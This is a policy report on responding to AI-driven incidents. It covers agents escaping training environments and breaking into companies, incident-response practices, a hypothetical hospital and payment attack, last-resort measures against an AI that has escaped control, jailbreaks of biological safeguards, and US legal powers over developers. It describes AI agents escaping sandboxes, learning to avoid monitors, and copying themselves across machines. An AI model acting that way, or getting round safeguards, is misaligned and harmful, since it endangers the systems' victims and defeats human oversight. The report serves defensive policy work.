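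An incident during a training run needs extra care because training reinforces behaviour that scores well, so a model that raised its score by breaking out of its environment may learn to do it again. If the developer penalises every escape that a monitor catches, the model may instead learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore ask for a recovery procedure that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

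OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows a limit of the replay test. Two days later, its agents escaped again through a flaw OpenAI did not know about, and went on to break into Hugging Face. A replay would have checked only the flaws OpenAI had already blocked. Restricting communication between agents and investigating similar agents would have been more likely to help, because these practices might have exposed the agents' messages to each other.

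The last three practices cover reporting. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it only passed through them, and share timelines and transcripts with the response teams of those affected (practice 8). They should meet their legal reporting duties and then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near-misses (practice 9). They should also inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible (practice 10).

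Because the practices are voluntary, the agencies cannot penalise a developer for ignoring them. But according to the National Law Review, they will probably become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which could matter to courts and insurers. The practices draw on existing cybersecurity guidance and CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That is a sensible basis for advice, though it doesn't show how many escapes the practices would prevent.

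The guidance asks developers to revoke only the credentials under their own control. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar points out that victims therefore have to find and cancel any credentials the agent obtained on their systems, and keep their own logs for long enough to investigate. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini, its AI model, had breached three companies in May, but organisations often delete logs after 90 days. By the time the developer notifies them, victims may have no independent record of what the agent did.

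### Hosted, stolen and open-weight models

The ten practices work best when the developer runs the model on its own servers. If someone has stolen the weights, or the developer has published them, the most powerful steps are no longer available.

| Step | Hosted by the developer | Stolen weights | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every copy | Developer can do it | Drops out | Drops out |
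| Suspend the attacker's account | Developer can do it | Only a company renting hardware to the thief can | Only a company hosting the model or renting hardware can |
| Revoke credentials the agent uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check similar agents | Developer can check its own servers | Developer cannot see the thief's agents | Each user has to check separately |
| Preserve the weights | Yes | Developer has the original, but the thief may have changed his copy | Public copy available, but the user may have changed his |
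| Preserve logs of the attack | Developer, harness operator and victim | Victim; the thief's machine if police seize it | Victim; the host's or user's machine |
| Fix the model | Developer can replace it everywhere | Stolen copies keep the fault | Old copies keep the fault |

If someone is copying a model's weights out of a developer's network, responders may have a short time to stop the transfer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. A developer that notices the unusual traffic in the first hour can cut the connection before the copy finishes, but a log review the next morning would be too late.

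After the transfer, the thief still needs somewhere to run the model. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory would take at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each. That is far more than an ordinary office has, so responders can ask cloud companies to look for new customers who rented such machines soon after the theft. This search is much less useful against a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre. A thief can also compress the model to run on less hardware, though this usually makes it less capable.

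Smaller open-weight models need much less computing power. The University of Toronto worm ran on local copies, so responders could not have stopped it by calling a developer. Taking the weights off a website would only slow new users. Responders have to protect the targets instead, by patching flaws, revoking passwords and separating networks. However, any defender can download the same model and study how it behaves. If a model's weights were stolen, the developer can give investigators the original to test, though the thief may have altered the stolen copy.

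### A hospital and payment attack over 72 hours

In a hypothetical case, a security company sets 300 agents, running on a hosted frontier model, to find flaws in practice copies of hospital and payment software. Someone has left the practice network connected to the internet, and the agents start breaking into real systems. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, nurses at one hospital group lose access to patient records and a card processor starts refusing payments. Two smaller organisations are also affected, and none of the four victims knows about the others.

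| Time after the first alarm | Decision | Who decides | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Which hospital systems to disconnect | The hospital group's executive on call | Disconnecting everything, including systems that patients depend on |
| 6 hours | Whether to stop 300 agents or a wider group | The developer, at the request of the FBI and CISA | Waiting for certainty about the cause |
| 24 hours | Whether victims can reconnect | Each victim, with advice from the coordination group | Assuming that the attack ended when the agents stopped |
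| 72 hours | Whether the developer can restart the agents | The developer's senior leaders | Giving in to pressure from customers before testing the new controls |

In the first hour, the hospital group doesn't need to know that AI is involved. It can cut off e-mail and office computers, move to paper records, and keep laboratory equipment and patient monitors on a separate internal network. If it has never listed which systems depend on each other, its staff may disconnect the pharmacy along with the e-mail server. Staff should leave the damaged servers untouched until someone has copied them. A call to either the FBI or CISA brings in both agencies.

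By the sixth hour, CISA has seen the same pattern at several victims, and the developer has matched the activity to the security company's account. The developer can suspend that account within minutes, but other customers may have made the same mistake with the same model, so it should also pause agents running cybersecurity tests. It can leave unrelated agents running, such as one that schedules appointments at another hospital.

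If the number of victims doubles every six hours, the original four have become eight by now and would reach 64 by hour 24. Waiting those 18 hours to find out exactly what went wrong would mean eight times as many victims, while pausing cybersecurity tests unnecessarily would lose the developer's customers a day's work. The doubling rate is an assumption, and the attack would slow as the agents ran out of easy targets, but waiting would make sense only if the developer believed the spread was almost over.

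At 24 hours, the coordination group includes the FBI, CISA, intelligence officials, the Treasury, Health and Human Services and the developer. The agents have stopped, but stolen passwords may still work, and the agents may have left behind ordinary programs that keep running without a model. A payment processor that reconnects because it sees no new activity could expose its banks to both. Shops that can't take cards will press it to hurry, and the Treasury may too. The processor could reconnect one bank first and watch the traffic before adding others. Criminals may also phone customers pretending to be from their bank, a risk that a former FBI cyber official raised in Matthews' article.

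At 72 hours, many of the people making decisions have hardly slept. In 2022 guidance cited by Matthews, CISA warned that a prolonged response could exhaust staff and stretch resources. The developer should therefore bring in rested people before deciding whether to restart. In this case a replay is a strong test because the developer knows the cause. If the new controls keep the recorded agents inside the practice network, the developer can restart a few cybersecurity tests and watch them closely. CAISSI could check the results, but it has no power under the October practices to prevent a restart.

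The six-hour decision would be very different if the model were open-weight. The FBI could ask the security company to switch off its own servers, and the company would probably agree. But if the operator were a criminal nobody could identify, the number of victims would keep growing until defenders closed the flaws, which would probably take much longer than 72 hours.

### Last-resort measures against an uncontrolled AI

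Those steps assume that responders can cut an agent off from its model, its hardware or its targets. Somani and colleagues call it a loss of control when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. If such a system had copied itself to machines in many countries, governments might consider measures that would also do enormous damage to the public. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to justifying such measures.

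The least drastic option would be to shut down whole data centres that might hold a copy of the model. A frontier model needs a lot of hardware, so this could work if officials knew where to look. But it could also cut off essential services for customers who have nothing to do with the incident. Governments could reduce that disruption by finding out beforehand which of these services can switch to a second site and how long each would take.

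Shutting down the internet would be much harder. Egypt's government cut off nearly all access for five days in 2011, but it only had to give orders to a handful of providers. The global internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, with no single way to turn them all off. A partial shutdown would leave the AI other routes. Even after a complete shutdown, copies of the AI would remain on disconnected machines and could resume when the connection returned. During the shutdown, banks could not settle payments, and responders could not send out patches or easily talk to each other.

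A government could also release software, or another AI, to find and delete copies of the model. In 2003 someone tried a simple version of this with Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and patched the flaw it used. Welchia's own traffic overwhelmed many networks. An AI built for the purpose would be more capable, but it would have to break into private computers around the world. The government would also need to be confident that it could control the new AI, and it would have little reason to be if it had just lost control of another.

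The most extreme option would be to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a very large area. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, and disabled several satellites. Nobody could aim the pulse at the AI alone, so it could shut down power, water and medical care for millions of people, while a shielded data centre with its own generators might survive. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launch for an attack.

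A rough calculation shows how demanding the case for such measures should be. Let *p* be the probability that the AI will cause a catastrophe if nobody uses the measure, *q* the probability that the measure would prevent it, *H* the harm of the catastrophe and *C* the harm that the measure itself would do. On expected harm alone, the measure is worth using only if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 20%, *C* has to be less than 2% of *H*. Shutting down a few data centres might meet that condition. A nuclear detonation would not, unless *H* were roughly the death of most of humanity, and someone who believed *H* was that large could justify almost any measure even if *p* were small. The formula is therefore dangerous if officials rely on a guess about *p* during a crisis. They would also have to compare each measure with the next milder one, since shutting down data centres might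 remove most of the risk on its own.

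## Responding to a biological incident

Closing the account of the person who made a pathogen does not stop it from spreading, whereas disconnecting the model behind a cyberattack may stop the attack. Most of the early work in a biological incident therefore falls to doctors, laboratories and health departments. They can do nearly all of it without knowing that a model was involved.

### From the first patients to a national response

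Suppose a hospital admits four people in one week with a severe pneumonia that its usual tests cannot explain. A doctor calls the county health department, which finds three similar patients across the city. Nobody has reason yet to suspect that an AI model was involved. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief, publishes the main federal plan for such an outbreak. According to the plan, the *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), the first sign of an attack may be patients with an unexplained illness, and many people may catch the disease before anyone detects it. Officials could also get a warning from air samplers in many American cities or from health departments that track symptoms in emergency rooms.

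The hospital sends samples to a laboratory that can test for dangerous agents. Doctors learn from the result which drugs might work and whether patients can infect each other. Getting full information about an agent can take hours, days or months, so health officials start with measures that suit several possible diseases, such as isolating patients, protecting hospital staff and tracing contacts. If cases rise faster than officials can trace contacts, wider restrictions become the more efficient way to slow the disease, though they disrupt many more lives.

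The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) can declare a public health emergency, which lets the department suspend some legal requirements, spend from an emergency fund and approve governors' requests to reassign health workers whose salaries it pays. If the President also declares a national emergency, HHS can waive certain Medicare and Medicaid rules. A third declaration, under the Stafford Act, lets FEMA provide disaster relief. None of these declarations requires knowing who or what caused the outbreak, and agencies can use their ordinary powers before any declaration.

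HHS can send medicines and protective equipment from the Strategic National Stockpile. For a new pathogen there may be no proven drug or vaccine, so regulators may have to authorise an unapproved one for emergency use. Supplies could also run out. The 2023 annex has only a placeholder for the process of allocating scarce health resources, and it lists which workers should get protective equipment and medicines first as an unresolved policy issue. These gaps would probably cause more trouble in the first week than any uncertainty about AI.

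### HHS, CDC, the FBI and FEMA

State and local authorities hold most of the legal powers in an outbreak and carry out most of the response. Four federal bodies have the largest supporting roles.

| Body | Role in a biological incident |
|---|---|
| HHS | Leads the federal health response. Its Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) decides when to bring in other agencies |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS | Investigates the outbreak, alerts doctors and health departments |
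| FBI | Leads the criminal investigation and judges whether a threat is credible |
| FEMA | Coordinates relief and supplies; leads jointly with HHS after a Stafford Act declaration |

A deliberate release can look like a natural outbreak. Agencies therefore treat every suspected crime involving a biological agent as deliberate until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI's director, decides otherwise. The FBI and CDC may then investigate together. Health officials tell the FBI where and when patients may have caught the disease and which strain the laboratory found. The FBI tells them about planned searches, stolen supplies and anything it learns about the method of release. FEMA wants this exchange to begin before anyone has confirmed a crime, because a delay could let the disease spread and make the suspect harder to catch.

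The annex lists what each side should share, but neither list includes a suspect's conversations with an AI model. Officials could add these conversations without changing who leads. They would also need a quick way to give doctors the medically useful parts, since some threat information may be classified and doctors rarely have security clearances. FEMA's solution is an unclassified summary for first responders, and the same approach would work for a dangerous transcript.

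Some of the offices have changed since FEMA wrote the annex in 2023, so a duty officer who relied on that text alone might call an office that no longer exists. HHS announced in March 2025 that it would move ASPR into CDC, yet the department-wide response plan (HHS, 2024), which HHS updated in March 2026, still describes ASPR as a separate division responsible for maintaining the plan. HHS also announced about 2,400 job cuts at CDC in spring 2025 and later reversed some of them. During the West African Ebola epidemic, HHS worked alongside the US Agency for International Development, which the administration closed in 2025. FEMA continued to work on the annex, publishing its *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025) in February 2025.

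### What ten days' delay would cost

If cases double every three days, a ten-day delay multiplies them by 2^(10/3), or about ten, so 50 cases become roughly 500. If each patient has 20 close contacts, health workers have to find about 10,000 people instead of 1,000, probably with the same staff.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which officials will know only roughly at first. The same delay multiplies cases by about three if they double every six days, and by 32 if they double every two days. Growth also slows as people become frightened and stay at home. Some agents don't spread between people, so cases would not double in this way, but patients who started treatment late could still die.

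Proof that a model had helped would change few of the decisions that officials have to make in the first week.

| Decision | What officials need to know | Effect of learning that a model helped |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate patients and trace contacts | Whether and how the disease spreads | None |
| Choose medicines | The agent and its resistance to drugs | None, unless the conversation identifies the agent |
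| Send supplies | Where the patients are and how many | None |
| Close a building or restrict travel | Where people caught the disease | Little |
| Look for a culprit | Signs of a crime | Gives the FBI another source of evidence |
| Warn AI developers and DNA suppliers | How the suspect obtained help and materials | Large |

The main exception is a conversation that reveals what the agent is, or where and when the suspect released it. If cases were doubling every three days and this information let health workers start effective control measures two days sooner, there would be about 37% fewer cases when those measures began (1 − 2^(−2/3)). The FBI should pass such facts to health officials within the hour. But a notebook with the same facts would help just as much, since doctors don't urgently need to know who or what explained the pathogen to the suspect.

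A few specialists can investigate the model's role while everyone else responds to the outbreak. Officials would do more harm than good if they held back medicines or a public warning until the specialists had an answer.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. When doctors in Florida confirmed the first case on 4 October, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said there was no evidence of terrorism and mentioned that the patient had drunk from a stream. Within weeks health officials had recommended long courses of antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have breathed in spores, which they could do without knowing who had sent the letters.

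Their worst mistake was to think that a sealed envelope posed little danger to the postal workers who sorted it. After an aide opened one of the letters in Senator Tom Daschle's office on 15 October, Senate staff quickly received antibiotics, but the Brentwood mail centre in Washington, which had sorted the letter, stayed open until 21 October. Two of its workers died. Identifying the sender on 15 October would not have corrected this mistake, which was about how the spores spread.

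The FBI took nearly seven years to name Bruce Ivins as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. It spent much of the early investigation on Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher whom the Attorney General publicly called a "person of interest" in 2002. Hatfill sued, and in 2008 the government settled for about $5.8 million. By then investigators had turned to Ivins, an anthrax specialist at an Army laboratory, partly because genetic tests linked the spores to a flask in his care. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department announced the next month that he had acted alone, and closed the case in 2010.

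No court tested that conclusion. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office criticised how the FBI validated its genetic tests. The Justice Department also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory, so these reviews weakened the case against him but did not clear him.

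A chatbot transcript might have shortened the investigation of the 2001 anthrax attacks by showing what a suspect planned and when. It might also have strengthened the FBI's mistaken suspicion of Steven Hatfill, a biodefence researcher. An innocent biodefence researcher could ask a model hundreds of questions that might alarm a detective who did not know the field.

### Conversation records, other users and other developers

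Once the FBI has reason to think a suspect used a model, it should ask the developer to preserve the account's records before they are automatically deleted. Useful records include conversations, uploaded files, log-in details and any warnings the safeguards produced. Investigators would normally need a warrant to read the conversations, though US law generally lets a communications provider hand over records voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

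As in a cyber incident, the developer should also keep the version of the model that the suspect used, along with its safeguards, so that specialists can test what information a novice could get from it. Horizon notes that the Commerce Department's AI centre has a mandate to lead such evaluations, and that the nuclear weapons laboratories could host classified ones. Whichever runs the tests should use a sealed system, since the answers could be as dangerous as the suspect's original conversation.

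Other people may be trying the same thing, so the developer should search its records for similar requests. Most of the results will be false alarms. Suppose that ten of a developer's 10 million users are seriously trying to cause an outbreak. A search that finds nine of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest will return about 1,009 people, fewer than 1% of whom are dangerous. People with biological training need to review the list before the developer sends any names to the FBI.

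During an outbreak, a developer that suspended every user who had bypassed its biological safeguards might lock out people who were developing a test or treatment for the disease. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a September report from Anthropic about working scientists who had bypassed the company's biological safeguards, including controls on access from certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

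A suspect who got past one model's safeguards, or his friends, may have tried the same method on other models. The developer of the first model should describe the method privately to its competitors, who can check within hours whether it works on their own models. Developers already look for such weaknesses. OpenAI, for instance, has offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that reliably defeats ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In an emergency, developers could block the suspect's method and closely related requests for a few days. Blocking every question about viruses would be quicker but would hurt hospitals and health departments that use the same models, unless developers gave them separate access.

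The government would mostly have to ask for this help. Congress has not passed a law giving federal agencies broad authority over the use of AI in biology, according to the Congressional Research Service.

If the suspect ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer has no records to preserve or search. For future models with serious national security risks, Wasil and colleagues suggest the government could forbid publication of the weights or require a safety case first. During such an incident, responders would have to concentrate on the physical materials the suspect needs.

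### Warning companies that make DNA

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, and some print it on a benchtop machine. A supplier can compare an order with known dangerous sequences and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. After an attack, the FBI could give suppliers the suspect's name, addresses and payment details. If laboratory tests suggested that the pathogen was engineered, cleared specialists could also tell suppliers what to look for in past and pending orders. They should do this privately, because a public warning might alert an accomplice or spread dangerous information.

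Whether suppliers can respond quickly depends partly on the rules they follow day to day. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required scientists with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in his order.

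*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, explains that anyone who receives federal life-science money will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that NIST has tested and keep records for at least eight years. The screening companies will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop DNA synthesisers will have to block any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

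The eight years of records could be especially useful after an attack, because a suspect may have placed an order long before anyone fell ill. But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals that pay with private money. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening. In an emergency before October 2027, some suppliers may be able to search their orders for the FBI within minutes, but others may have kept few records.

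NIST has also warned that current screening tools could miss some sequences designed with AI. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls for a standard screening system that uses AI, because existing tools rely on lists and vary in quality. The November policy imposes duties on suppliers and their customers, but not on the companies that develop AI models or biological design software. A developer that notices a suspicious design therefore has no duty under the policy to warn a supplier.

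Support for a wider law is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed in June, asks for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, proposes covering private orders and requiring companies to report customers who fail a legitimacy check. Both the House and the Senate have bipartisan bills, and major American suppliers back legislation for the whole market. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) warns of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. She also argues that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. That could extend screening to some orders placed abroad, but not to suppliers that never sell to the United States.

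### How much a model helps a novice

The best experimental evidence on uplift comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together represented the work of building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

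Only nine people completed the whole sequence, 5.2% of the group with a model and 6.6% of the group without. This difference could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial would probably not have detected the effect even if a model had doubled the success rate.

Results on the separate tasks suggest that the models gave a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and the widest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without models. No single task showed a statistically significant difference. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

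Tests of written plans have shown larger effects. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that people who used the model scored about two and a half times as high on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people who had only the internet. The groups were small, and someone with a good plan would still have to do the laboratory work. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on the model because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help someone with basic training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

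Anthropic's September 2026 report adds evidence that skilled users can defeat safeguards, but it does not measure what a novice gained. Horizon cites Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who expects AI to transform biology soon, the way Mythos changed cybersecurity, but it notes that many others are sceptical.

The trial leaves three large uncertainties about current models. First, they are more capable than the models of mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with them. Second, the participants were novices, so the results are little evidence of what a model could do for a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step, or for someone who uses a model to direct an automated laboratory. Third, a trial measures the average effect on ordinary volunteers, but a government has to worry about the rare person who is highly capable and willing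 to keep trying for months.

A larger trial would settle some of this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part in 2025. They would have to recruit and supervise these participants quickly, because developers now replace their leading models within months.

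## Legal powers over the developer and the model

In both the cyber and the biological cases, responders mostly had to ask the developer for help. A developer that doubts the evidence or fears losing customers can refuse. Federal law gives officials several ways to pressure it, but Congress created nearly all of them for other purposes, such as controlling weapons technology, supplying the armed forces or punishing dishonest businesses.

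### The powers from mildest to strongest

| Measure | Main US authority | Who can use it | Speed | Strongest legal objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | None needed | Any official | Minutes | A threat behind the request can make it unlawful coercion |
| Subpoena or warrant | Criminal procedure | Prosecutors and the FBI; a judge approves warrants | Hours for a warrant, days or weeks for a subpoena | The demand is too broad |
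| Compelled information | Defense Production Act, section 705; Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Commerce and other agencies; the FTC | Days to weeks | Congress did not mean section 705 for supervising AI |
| Exclusion from government contracts | Two supply-chain laws | The Pentagon; under one law, other agencies too | Days | The supplier is not a "supply chain risk" |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act | Commerce | Immediate | Using a model remotely is not an export |
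| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The President, usually through the Treasury | Hours to days | The threat or the transaction is not foreign |
| Suspension under consumer law | FTC Act | The FTC, through a court or its own proceedings | Weeks or longer | The harm does not come from an unfair or deceptive practice |
| Court injunction | Computer crime law; state law | Victims, state attorneys general, sometimes the Justice Department | Hours for a temporary order | The developer has not broken a law |
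| Closure of communications facilities | Communications Act, section 706 | The President, in war or under threat of war | Hours after a proclamation | A data centre is not a communications facility |
| Order to stop training | No clear authority | Nobody clearly | Unknown | Congress has not authorised it |
| Government control of a company | Usually a new law | Congress, then the President | Weeks at best | The President cannot seize industry alone |

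### Requests, warrants and demands for information

A request works when the developer wants to stay on good terms with the government. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". The Constitution also limits such requests, because officials may not use threats to make a company suppress speech they dislike.

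If the developer refuses to hand over records, the FBI can ask a judge for a warrant. The warrant would let the FBI copy logs, and probably the model weights, but this would not stop the model. A judge can sometimes also order technical help under the All Writs Act of 1789. In 2016 a judge used the act to order Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that writing new software was an unreasonable burden and a form of compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone before a higher court could decide, so a developer could raise both objections again.

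Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies to support national defence. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A future president could restore the requirement without a new law, though a developer might argue that Congress intended the section for studies of defence industries, not permanent monitoring of AI. The FTC can also demand documents when it investigates a company. Either power would help officials understand an incident over several weeks, but a warrant is better suited to the first day.

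### How Commerce took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

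On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and takes effect without the public consultation that a new rule requires (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce normally uses these letters to stop sales to particular buyers, such as Chinese companies that want advanced chips. This one required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented.

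Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, leaving its older models available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the case as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It also warns that customers had to look for hidden uses of the two models, since their internal software might call one automatically.

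On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, the figure usually given for the suspension of Fable 5, but the public waited 19 days for the model.

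The administration and Anthropic never agreed about how dangerous the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the technique as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the technique was narrow and exposed no capability that other models lacked. When it repeated the Amazon researchers' exploit demonstration on eight other models, including much weaker ones, all eight succeeded. Anthropic had a large stake in the outcome of these tests, but other laboratories could check them easily.

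Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new filter. It says the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised the government earlier access to powerful models, quick notice of serious ways around safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the export letter gave officials leverage to seek commitments they could not have demanded directly under any federal statute.

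### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it knows of no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

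Officials would have the strongest legal case for applying export controls if a developer tried to send model weights abroad, because the weights are the technology itself. Ordinary users of Fable never received the weights. They typed questions and got answers from computers that Anthropic controlled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with cloud computing, which Commerce has traditionally treated as a service outside the export rules. Three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support that view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

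Commerce could reply that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein suggests this might be true of, for example, answers containing the information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers. Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. But Harvard Law Review notes that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct some of the original source code from it. The chance of copying a model by distillation is a similarly weak reason to call every conversation an export.

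The objections are strong, but courts may take a long time to rule on them. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. Congress also exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary challenges to agency action, so opponents have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In an emergency, the letter would probably achieve its purpose before any judge ruled on it.

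### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The government can also stop buying a developer's products. It did this to Anthropic in 2026 over a contract dispute rather than an incident. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for most purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services.

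Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. Lawfare identified only one earlier public use of either law. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

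| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Free speech claim | Upheld | Rejected |
| Due process claim | Upheld | Rejected |

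Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The law she applied targets covert acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin found it hard to reconcile the designation with Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

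The appeals court in Washington interpreted a broader law. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might prevent the model from doing necessary work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law covers (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

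Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed only one win. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Anthropic's victory in California still blocks the wider ban, so other federal agencies may use its products.

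An exclusion order would protect the government's computers during an incident but leave the model running for everyone else. The Washington ruling could also discourage a developer from cutting off a military customer during an emergency. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations.

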